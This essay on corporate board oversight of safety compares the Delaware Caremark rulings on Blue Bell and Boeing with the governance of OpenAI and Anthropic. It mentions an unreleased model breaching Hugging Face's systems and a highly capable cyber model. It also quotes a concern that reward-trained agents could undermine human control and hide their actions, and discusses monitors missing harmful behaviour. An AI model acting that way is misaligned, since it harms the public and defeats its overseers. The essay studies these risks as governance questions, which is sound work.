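One objection to applying these findings to AI is that people understand refineries and reactors much better than AI models. Engineers know roughly what pressure will burst a tank, and an inspector can measure how much of a pipe has corroded. Nobody can inspect an AI model in the same way, so a list of overdue tests may be of little use if the tests would miss the danger.

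This objection is right about the tests but does not explain what went wrong at BP or NASA. BP knew how to count overdue inspections, but its directors did not get the number. NASA's engineers did not know what such a large piece of foam would do, and the slide obscured that uncertainty. The less people understand a technology, the more directors need to hear about such doubts. The Department of Energy (2007) also thought the lessons applied to other technologies, and circulated the Baker Panel's findings to its own facilities a few months after they appeared.

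Even with better reporting, directors cannot learn about a danger that nobody in the company has noticed. Peer grades depend even more on understanding the technology. A nuclear evaluator knows from experience what a well-run plant looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of keeping highly capable AI models under control. An AI company could now start sending its directors lists of overdue tests and separate results for each model, but grades would be much less informative until evaluators had shown they could identify models already known to be dangerous.

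## What Delaware courts require of directors, from Blue Bell to Boeing

Delaware judges hold directors to a much lower standard than the best practice the Baker Panel applied to BP. Directors must make a good-faith effort at oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. They can breach it by having no system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or by consciously ignoring the reports they receive.

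### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. According to Harvard, the oversight duty is an extension of loyalty, so directors breach it only by acting in bad faith, which means knowingly failing to do their job. A director who skims a safety report and misses a warning has been careless, but one who understands the warning and chooses to do nothing may have acted in bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

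Shareholders usually bring these suits, on the company's behalf, because the company lost money. Any damages go to the company, not to the people an accident hurt. Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone, so the shareholders must first show that a majority of the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shearman & Sterling's *"Mission Critical" Board Oversight* (2021) quotes a judge who called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law".

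The rulings on Blue Bell and Boeing all came early in the lawsuits, before any witness had testified. At that stage, a judge assumes that the specific facts in the shareholders' complaint are true and decides whether the case can continue. Whichever side wins, the ruling does not decide whether the board was at fault or whether its oversight was good.

### The listeria tests that never reached Blue Bell's board

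Blue Bell Creameries was a privately held company that made only ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated its products, and three people died. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

Managers had known about problems for years. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* summarises the shareholder's complaint, which cited reports of unsanitary conditions from 2009 and positive listeria tests from 2013. StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a study aid for law students, lists five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. It reports that the board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after Blue Bell began a limited recall.

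Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* sets out the directors' reasonable-sounding defence that Blue Bell complied with government rules, had sanitation manuals, used outside testers and auditors, and had managers who told the board about operations. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted this defence in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2018) and dismissed the case, reasoning that the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's monitoring worked, not about whether it existed.

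Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). The manuals and tests had informed managers, but no board committee was responsible for food safety and no procedure required managers to report on it regularly to the directors. The court found that the minutes contained "no board-level discussion" of the bad results (quoted in Skadden, 2019). General updates were not enough, the court reasoned, because management at any company's board meeting is likely to "touch on some operational issue" (quoted in Bartholomew, 2019).

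Blue Bell's directors therefore could not defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them about the listeria, because the claim was that they had failed to arrange to be told. They could have avoided this by reviewing the results of all new listeria tests at every meeting. An AI company's board could just as easily ask for every failed safety test, although most AI test results are much harder to interpret than a positive listeria test.

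The Supreme Court also revived a separate claim against two managers, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse. It doubted that one director, W.J. Rankin, could judge them impartially. Rankin had spent decades at Blue Bell, owed his promotions to the Kruse family, and had a building named after him following a local fundraising campaign. Judges may thus consider the kind of personal ties that Hwang and Kim found among formally independent directors.

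### Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software pushed the plane's nose down because it relied on a single faulty sensor. Boeing had not adequately explained the software to pilots or regulators.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let shareholders' claim against the directors proceed on both grounds, the lack of a reporting system and the failure to heed a warning. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but focused on financial risk, and it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until its grounding in 2019. A former director, John Briggs, had observed that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

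The first crash was a warning, but according to Shearman & Sterling, the directors did not ask management for information about it, and management took more than a week to report to them. The directors then "passively accepted" management's assurance that the plane was safe. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) notes that the court faulted them for ignoring red flags between the two crashes, when they might still have acted to prevent the second.

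Boeing's lead director later told the press that the board had met within 24 hours of the first crash, looked into safety and decided that the plane could keep flying. The court concluded that these claims misinformed the public. They probably also hurt the directors' case, because they described a proper response and so made it harder for the directors to claim they didn't know one was needed.

The two sides settled in November 2021, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to change its board:

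- A new Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors would oversee the safety of its products.
- A new safety organisation inside the company would report to that committee and to the chief engineer.
- At least three directors would have experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.
- The chief executive would no longer chair the board.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX lost its door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to replace defective rivets and had never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal.

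Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge. The facts here come from her opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026). This time the shareholders could not complain that the board had no reporting system. The directors had discussed safety at every meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers had to tell the directors about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout.

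The shareholders argued instead that the directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags, and filled 95 pages with examples from reports to the board and its committees. They also said the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their broader theory, that a company which fails again after promising reforms should face stiffer liability.

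On 13 August 2026, Zurn dismissed every claim. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, draw four conditions for a red flag from her opinion:

- The directors actually saw the warning.
- It showed so clear a need to act that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- It pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
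- It was not about a routine business risk.

Most of the shareholders' examples failed at least one of these. Boeing's directors knew that the company had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and that its suppliers were sending it defective parts, but the judge treated both as business risks, which directors have wide discretion to manage. Boeing's directors had also heard about debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools, but the complaint did not link either problem to the missing bolts.

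Two of the examples are harder to dismiss. One is noncompliant stamping, in which Boeing workers sometimes certified a manufacturing step incorrectly. In 2023, the board's audit committee received a report that the problem had remained "steady" since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Managers had investigated the causes, added training and simplified instructions. The judge therefore treated this as a continuing risk that management was working on rather than a red flag that required the board to step in.

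The other example involves records of removed parts, which were missing in the door plug case. The board's reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said these notices were about failures to keep such records. The judge rejected the example because the complaint did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

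This follows from a test that depends on what directors knew. Under that test, a report that said "the FAA has found that we do not record removed parts" would have put the directors at greater legal risk than one that merely mentioned formal notices. A conscientious director would have asked what the notices were about, but a director who did not ask was legally safer.

The argument about production targets also failed. The shareholders relied on a ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly chosen to break safety laws and endanger miners to save money. Boeing's records, by contrast, showed that in December 2022 managers gave the board yellow and red warnings about staffing, quality and suppliers, and pushed back production deadlines by months in the same presentation.

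### Why regular bad news helped the directors

Zurn took the stream of worrying reports as a sign that managers were telling the directors about problems, as they should, rather than that the directors were ignoring them. She agreed with the defence that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and warned that the shareholders' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

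This approach makes sense because if any candid report could later become evidence against directors, they would have a motive to ask for fewer reports, and managers would have an excuse to write blander ones. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less, which suggests that managers already have a reason to withhold information and that giving them another would do harm.

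However, this approach makes it unclear when a recurring problem becomes a board's responsibility. If two years without improvement are not enough, five might not be either, as long as management keeps announcing new measures. Delaware law did not apply to the board of BP, a British company, but under the reasoning in the Boeing case, the general warnings BP's directors received before the Texas City explosion would probably not have counted as red flags.

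Another judge on the same court took a broader view in a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank. Yim and colleagues report that she treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag and accepted that several weaker warnings could add up to one. She also held that the directors might have acted in bad faith by taking a year and a half to end illegal practices. The two rulings are partly compatible, because the bank's directors had allegedly delayed on purpose while they looked for a way to replace the income, and Boeing's directors had made no such choice. But a board cannot learn from these rulings exactly how much delay the law tolerates.

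### Comparing the two Boeing boards

The two cases offer an unusual before-and-after comparison of one company under the same legal duty and the same judge.

| | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety on the board's agenda | Not regularly | Every meeting |
| Response to the accident | Accepted management's assurance after more than a week | Safety committee met within a day |
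| Harm | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Result of the lawsuit | Allowed to proceed, then settled for $237.5 million | Dismissed |

The comparison is good evidence that the reforms led directors to learn more about safety and to ask about accidents sooner. It is also good evidence that such changes protect directors in court.

The blowout is poor evidence about whether Boeing's aircraft became safer. It injured fewer people than the crashes largely because of luck, since losing part of the fuselage at 15,000 feet could easily have killed someone. The causes also differed, because the crashes involved software design and the blowout involved factory work. After the blowout, the FAA identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules, so problems were still widespread two years after the settlement. Without the reforms, there might have been more breaches, or the same number. Boeing's record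 alone cannot show which, especially because the company also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic.

The reforms may have been weakest when the board had to act on what it heard. Boeing's directors lacked information about safety in 2018, but in 2023 they had a report of a problem that had not improved in two years, and they left the problem to management. That may have been the right decision, but the court did not have to decide that question.

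### Whether the duty covers the safety of AI models

Delaware courts are stricter about risks they call mission critical, such as food safety at Blue Bell. Harvard finds no clear test for identifying them. Thompson Coburn's *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* suggests asking whether the company could operate lawfully without actively monitoring the risk. Comparing a frontier AI company with Blue Bell may be a better guide. The AI company's models are most of what it sells, many members of the public use them, and one serious accident could shut the business down. A judge would probably consider the safety of those models mission critical, although no Delaware court appears to have ruled on the directors of such a company.

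Whether safety is also a legal obligation matters more. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn distinguished business risk from compliance with positive law, meaning statutes, regulations and other binding rules. Directors can decide how much business risk to accept, but not whether to obey the law. She cited a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major cyberattack. The judge in that case observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

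That judge could imagine an extreme hypothetical in which it might happen, and Harvard suggests that a sufficiently dangerous use of AI could be one. This seems optimistic, because the judge was imagining directors who act in bad faith. The scale of a possible disaster would not be enough without evidence of what the directors knew and chose to ignore.

Aircraft makers work under detailed rules that cover even the records of removed parts. AI developers have far fewer rules, though some now exist in California and Europe. Directors who knowingly let a company skip a legally required test could be in serious legal trouble. But if no rule sets a standard for the test, a decision to rely on a weak one looks like a business judgement. Directors therefore have a stronger legal reason to check that people followed a safety process than to check that the process detects danger.

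Directors can meet these requirements without knowing whether a safety test worked, as the imaginary release with the crashed test networks shows. The company had a reporting system and a board safety committee, so its directors would not be in the same position as Blue Bell's. The board paper did not mention the crashes, so the directors had no red flag to ignore. If the model later helped someone break into a hospital's computers, they would almost certainly escape liability, even though they had approved the release based on a faulty test. Directors who received a false account of their company's safety reviews, as OpenAI's directors say they did, would also almost certainly escape liability unless something had alerted them that the account was false.

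*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the law professor Pierluigi Matera on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, considers companies that use AI to decide which problems reach the board. Matera argues that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning the system never produced, but that if they learn the system is missing problems, doing nothing could count as bad faith. He gives a fall in the number of alerts as one possible sign. At an AI company, a report that testers had slipped harmful behaviour past a monitor would be a similar sign.

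In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware courts extended the duty of oversight to company officers, so a head of safety who deliberately kept a serious problem from the board could also be liable. But shareholders will struggle to enforce this duty if the directors are independent. In the 2026 Boeing case, the claims against 13 officers failed because the directors, who faced no serious risk of liability themselves, could decide whether Boeing should sue.

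### Who could sue an AI company's directors

Boeing's shareholders included large public pension funds with money at stake and the lawyers to sue over it. Fewer parties could bring such a suit against the directors of AI companies.

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so its main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have used that role to reach agreements with OpenAI, but they have many other charities to watch and may not notice a problem in one company's safety testing.

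Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can bring an oversight claim like those against Boeing. But if they claim that directors failed to balance the company's public purpose against profit, Delaware's statute requires that they together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion. Few investors own that much, and those who do may be business partners who would rather raise a concern in private. Members of the public whom the company is supposed to benefit cannot bring this claim.

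Shareholders who bring oversight claims also sue over losses to the company. If a model seriously harmed other people while the company's value kept rising, shareholders would have little to recover and so little reason to sue. The victims might have claims against the company under other laws, but they could not bring an oversight claim against its directors.

### What shareholders can see

Shareholders usually build an oversight case from the company's own records, which section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect. Since the law was amended in 2025, they have mostly been limited to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions. They generally cannot get emails between managers, though a court can order a company to produce more in some circumstances. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that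 formal board materials have become especially important.

In the imaginary release, a shareholder could probably get the board paper with its one reassuring sentence, but not the test logs that record the crashes. The shareholder would see roughly what the directors saw. That is fair for judging whether the directors ignored a warning, but it makes it much harder to find out what managers left out, and so whether the reporting system was adequate.

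*Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that the judge confined the Boeing shareholders to the records they had obtained under section 220, although documents were emerging in related litigation. This may have made little difference to them, because they had already conceded that Boeing's records gave them "more than enough information", according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*. The restriction would matter more to shareholders of a company with less detailed board papers.

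### Real oversight or a paper record

Most lawyers who have written about the 2026 ruling think it rewards boards for doing their job. Debevoise calls it reassuring to engaged boards and advises them to record who is responsible for each problem and what they are doing about it. Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads it as confirming that the law requires a good-faith effort, not infallibility. Both firms advise companies and their directors, and another favourable account, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, comes from the firm that defended Boeing's directors. Their reading still has substance, because after 2021 Boeing's board spent more time on safety and had better-qualified people to do it, which is more than it would have needed to do just to produce a paper record.

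On a less flattering reading, a board can protect itself by receiving reports and noting management's plans, whether or not anything improves. In its article, Thompson Coburn urges boards to demand unfiltered information, but also tells directors that the "wrong" response is better than none. That is probably correct as legal advice, but it would be worrying advice for a board deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

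Delaware may also be wary of driving companies away. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to them. There is no evidence that this competition influenced the Boeing ruling, which rests on long-established principles, but it makes a much stricter duty for directors unlikely.

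Each reading is right about a different part of a board's work. The law gives directors a strong reason to make sure safety information reaches them, which Blue Bell's directors had not done, but only a weak reason to question that information or act on it. An AI company's board that did only the legal minimum would hear about safety regularly but could still approve every release.

Directors could hold themselves to more than this by deciding in advance what would make them act. When Boeing's board first heard about incorrect stamping, for example, it could have set a deadline for reducing the rate and agreed to slow production if the deadline was missed. An AI company's board could do the same with the share of harmful behaviour that its monitors miss. A cautious lawyer might advise against it, because a missed deadline in the minutes would be much easier for a shareholder to present as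 a red flag than another report of work in progress.

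## What AI companies' documents say their boards can see and decide

Blue Bell's directors had never arranged to be told about listeria. AI companies publish safety frameworks and file legal documents, which partly show outsiders what the companies' directors have arranged to be told. The most important details for oversight are which directors are responsible for safety, what managers must tell them, whether they can stop a release or a training run, and whether they have their own staff or advisers.

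Some of these documents bind a company more tightly than others. A safety framework is largely a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are harder to abandon, because those officials supervise its nonprofit parent. A prospectus, which a company files before selling shares to the public, is usually reliable on matters of fact, because investors can sue over false statements. All of these documents describe powers and duties, but directors can hold a power for years without using it.

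### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, included executives, among them the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days, so these two had to help judge their own work.

The committee now consists only of part-time directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring left OpenAI with two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business, a public benefit corporation. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, sits only on that board but can observe the business's board meetings. Until September 2026, all the other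 directors sat on both boards, so if the Foundation had overruled the business's board, almost everyone involved would have been overruling themselves.

The attorneys general obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI in return for allowing the restructuring. One requires the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two.

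However, OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A company that broke up such a team could call this either a safety decision or an ordinary staffing decision. The directors could consider the savings only if it was a staffing decision.

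### What managers must tell the committee

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which set the rules for the hypothetical release with the crashed test networks, still appears to be the latest version. OpenAI said when it published this version that the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. Managers do not have to send either report to the directors. The committee can demand both, but that right is most useful to directors who already suspect that something is missing.

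The advisory group's leadership rotates every year, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, presenting this as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation could also make a chair more cautious about blocking a launch, since they may soon work again for the managers who wanted it. A direct channel from the chair to the committee would help, but the framework does not provide one.

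In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI promises to present material changes in the framework to the committee and to publish them within 30 days. The changes also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Directors should therefore learn when the rules change, but OpenAI presents the changes to them "for oversight" and does not promise to wait for their approval.

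The same framework has no equivalent rule for safety incidents. Staff assess how serious an incident is, notify "appropriate internal teams" and report it to the authorities within any legal deadline. This part of the framework does not mention the directors or set a deadline for telling them. OpenAI also has an unpublished incident response plan, which may require staff to notify the committee's chair promptly, and a director could check this by reading it.

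OpenAI's safety rules fell behind its models in the summer of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising those rules, called the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

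OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model became this capable. Not For Private Gain points out that the existing version therefore specifies no safeguards for a Critical model. Unless managers gave them an unpublished standard, directors who reviewed Astra had nothing to compare its safeguards with and would have had to rely on management's opinion that the safeguards were sufficient.

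OpenAI's newest description of the process, announced in November 2026, is more demanding. It requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. This is an improvement, because the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This could be loose wording, or it could mean some decisions never reach a director.

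### Whether the committee can stop a model

Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, without waiting for the full board to reverse management's decision. It also has a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so it is hard to tell how far this right extends.

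It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, but the agreements, as Not For Private Gain describes them, mention halting only releases. A right to approve safety actions would probably cover training too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. The company's leaders decide whether to accept the advisory group's recommendations about those safeguards, and the committee only oversees their decisions.

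Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's questions and requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter was the person best placed to know, and his sworn testimony is evidence that the committee has real influence. The informal delays may matter more than the formal requests. Managers who have seen a launch delayed because the committee lacked data know that silence can hurt them, as it does Grossman's apple seller, so they have a reason to supply the data earlier next time. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays were or what the committee was worried about. It is also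 unclear how many releases the committee reviewed, so two formal requests could be a high rate or a low one. Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee, or because it asked for little.

The halting power is one of the few commitments that outsiders can check. Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments and rated five as compliant, including this one because of Kolter's testimony. It rated eight as "presumed compliant", usually because nothing public suggested otherwise, and three as potentially noncompliant. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. For much of the list, even a critical reader with legal training therefore had to rely on OpenAI's statements or on the lack of public evidence against them.

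### Who works for the committee

The business must give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time helping the Foundation oversee the business, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the expertise is almost entirely on management's side, though, given the question, it doesn't prove that he thinks the nonprofit has no oversight role.

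The Foundation could easily afford its own experts. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and twenty specialists at a generous $1 million each would cost $20 million, or 2% of that. Staff on loan from the business would know its systems better, but their careers would depend on the managers they were checking.

Under the agreements, the California attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The committee may have a similar right under its unpublished documents. If it does not, the attorney general, who meets with OpenAI from time to time, has a clearer right to independent advice than the directors who approve its models.

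### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but he will take no part in its model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI.

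Christiano can attend the business's board meetings as an observer but cannot vote. He therefore appears to be the second Foundation-only director whom the attorneys general required OpenAI to name by late October. As observers, he and Kolter can hear what managers tell the business's directors, so the committee's own papers are not their only source of information.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the results of a model. He expects AI systems to take over AI research within several months to several years, which could make them improve very quickly. He also worries that training agents to earn as much reward as possible could teach them to undermine human control and hide what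 they have done. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, but he joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

The committee's new director has done the kind of work it reviews. He can ask what share of harmful behaviour a monitor misses and judge whether the answer makes sense, which few directors of any company could do. He once worked with some of the people he will oversee, and research on chief executives' pay suggests that shared backgrounds can make a director less critical. This seems a minor worry here, because a company that wanted a quiet director would be unlikely to pick someone who publicly calls its industry's risks unacceptable.

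Christiano's appointment does not show that managers will give him what he needs or act on his objections. He wrote that it was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment is a reason to expect better questions, but by that standard it is too early to know what answers he will get.

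He may also struggle to show that a risk is too high under OpenAI's own rules. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such harm. In the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of several kinds of harm, but it still gives no figure for an acceptable risk. The committee could ask for those estimates and set a limit itself. Without a limit, a director who thinks that, say, a 4% risk is too high can cite only their own opinion if management disagrees.

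### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control among more groups than OpenAI does. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to protect that purpose. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that the company tries to insulate them from any financial interest in it.

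Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's account of the company's 2026 prospectus. Suppose the trust had elected five of nine directors and the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release. They would have to persuade those five to vote against it. If the five refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order the chief executive to stop or appoint someone else.

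The trustees' power to appoint new directors is a strong check on a company that becomes careless over months or years, but it is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch. The trustees would first need to know that something was wrong, and the new directors would then need time to understand the evidence.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. They keep this share even if the company issues more stock to the public. Employees vote on certain matters through a separate class of shares, largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus for his blog, thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

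OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives the arrangement some support. Employees there had no vote but still defeated the board by threatening to leave, and a trust that had lost the confidence of nearly everyone at Anthropic might not be able to govern it anyway. But the trust exists partly to resist the company's leaders when they are wrong, and it would be least able to do so when staff supported those leaders.

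### What Anthropic's directors see

The members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, carried by KSL. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He should be used to asking for evidence before a product goes on sale, although AI companies have no agreed equivalent of a drug trial. Neither man is known for testing AI systems, so the committee would probably need technical advisers more than OpenAI's does now.

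The report names the committee's members but does not mention staff or a power to stop a model. The full board could order a halt, as any board can, but the committee could do so alone only if the board has given it that authority. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. The trust still elects most of the board, but a senior manager has a say in who fills some of the other seats.

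*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed account of what managers send to the directors, but it covers an older version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, 2.2 from May 2025, the board received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and approved changes to the policy. The trust received the same reports, and Anthropic had to tell it about a decision to deploy a model before going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

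Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised its directors specific documents, whereas OpenAI promises its committee "visibility" and a right to ask. In the imaginary release, a director who automatically received the full capability report might have noticed the footnote about the crashes. Version 2.2 also allowed employees to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors.

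Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026, so these duties may have changed. *The Filing*, a later post on DEV Community, a site where anyone can publish, describes a trust with more power to check management, including the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. This would give the trustees independent advice that OpenAI's committee does not appear to have. But an unverified blog post is weak evidence for such an important claim, and these powers would do little for the board committee unless the trustees shared what they learned.

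There is less evidence that Anthropic's overseers have used their powers than that OpenAI's committee has. The trust used its right to choose directors when it appointed Narasimhan. No public testimony like Kolter's appears to describe the trust removing a director, or Anthropic's directors delaying a model. They may never have needed to, or may have done so in private.

The prospectus suggests that stopping a training run would be especially hard. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic is willing to give embedded evaluators continuing access inside the company but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it claims it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A halt would therefore not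 contradict what it told them, but a director who called for one would be arguing against the main business plan.

### How researchers scored twelve frameworks

It is hard to tell from one company's documents whether its promises are unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares twelve companies. It scores each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges a subject, and 90% means it covers the subject in comprehensive detail. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

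The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, and its average of 34% was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. These totals barely reflect board oversight, because governance is a quarter of the total and contains more than 15 criteria. If those criteria counted equally, a company that added a perfect board committee would gain less than two percentage points.

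For oversight by a board risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or below. For internal audit, Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework comes under the company's general internal audit. It was unclear whether its auditors check AI risks or only whether staff follow procedures. Anthropic scored 25% for internal audit, and seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero.

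Some of these scores are now out of date. Anthropic lost marks because version 2.2 of its policy named no risk committee, but the prospectus has since disclosed one. OpenAI's score does not include the powers its committee gained from the attorneys general, because the researchers graded only the safety frameworks. Little seems to have changed on internal audit at OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit unit.

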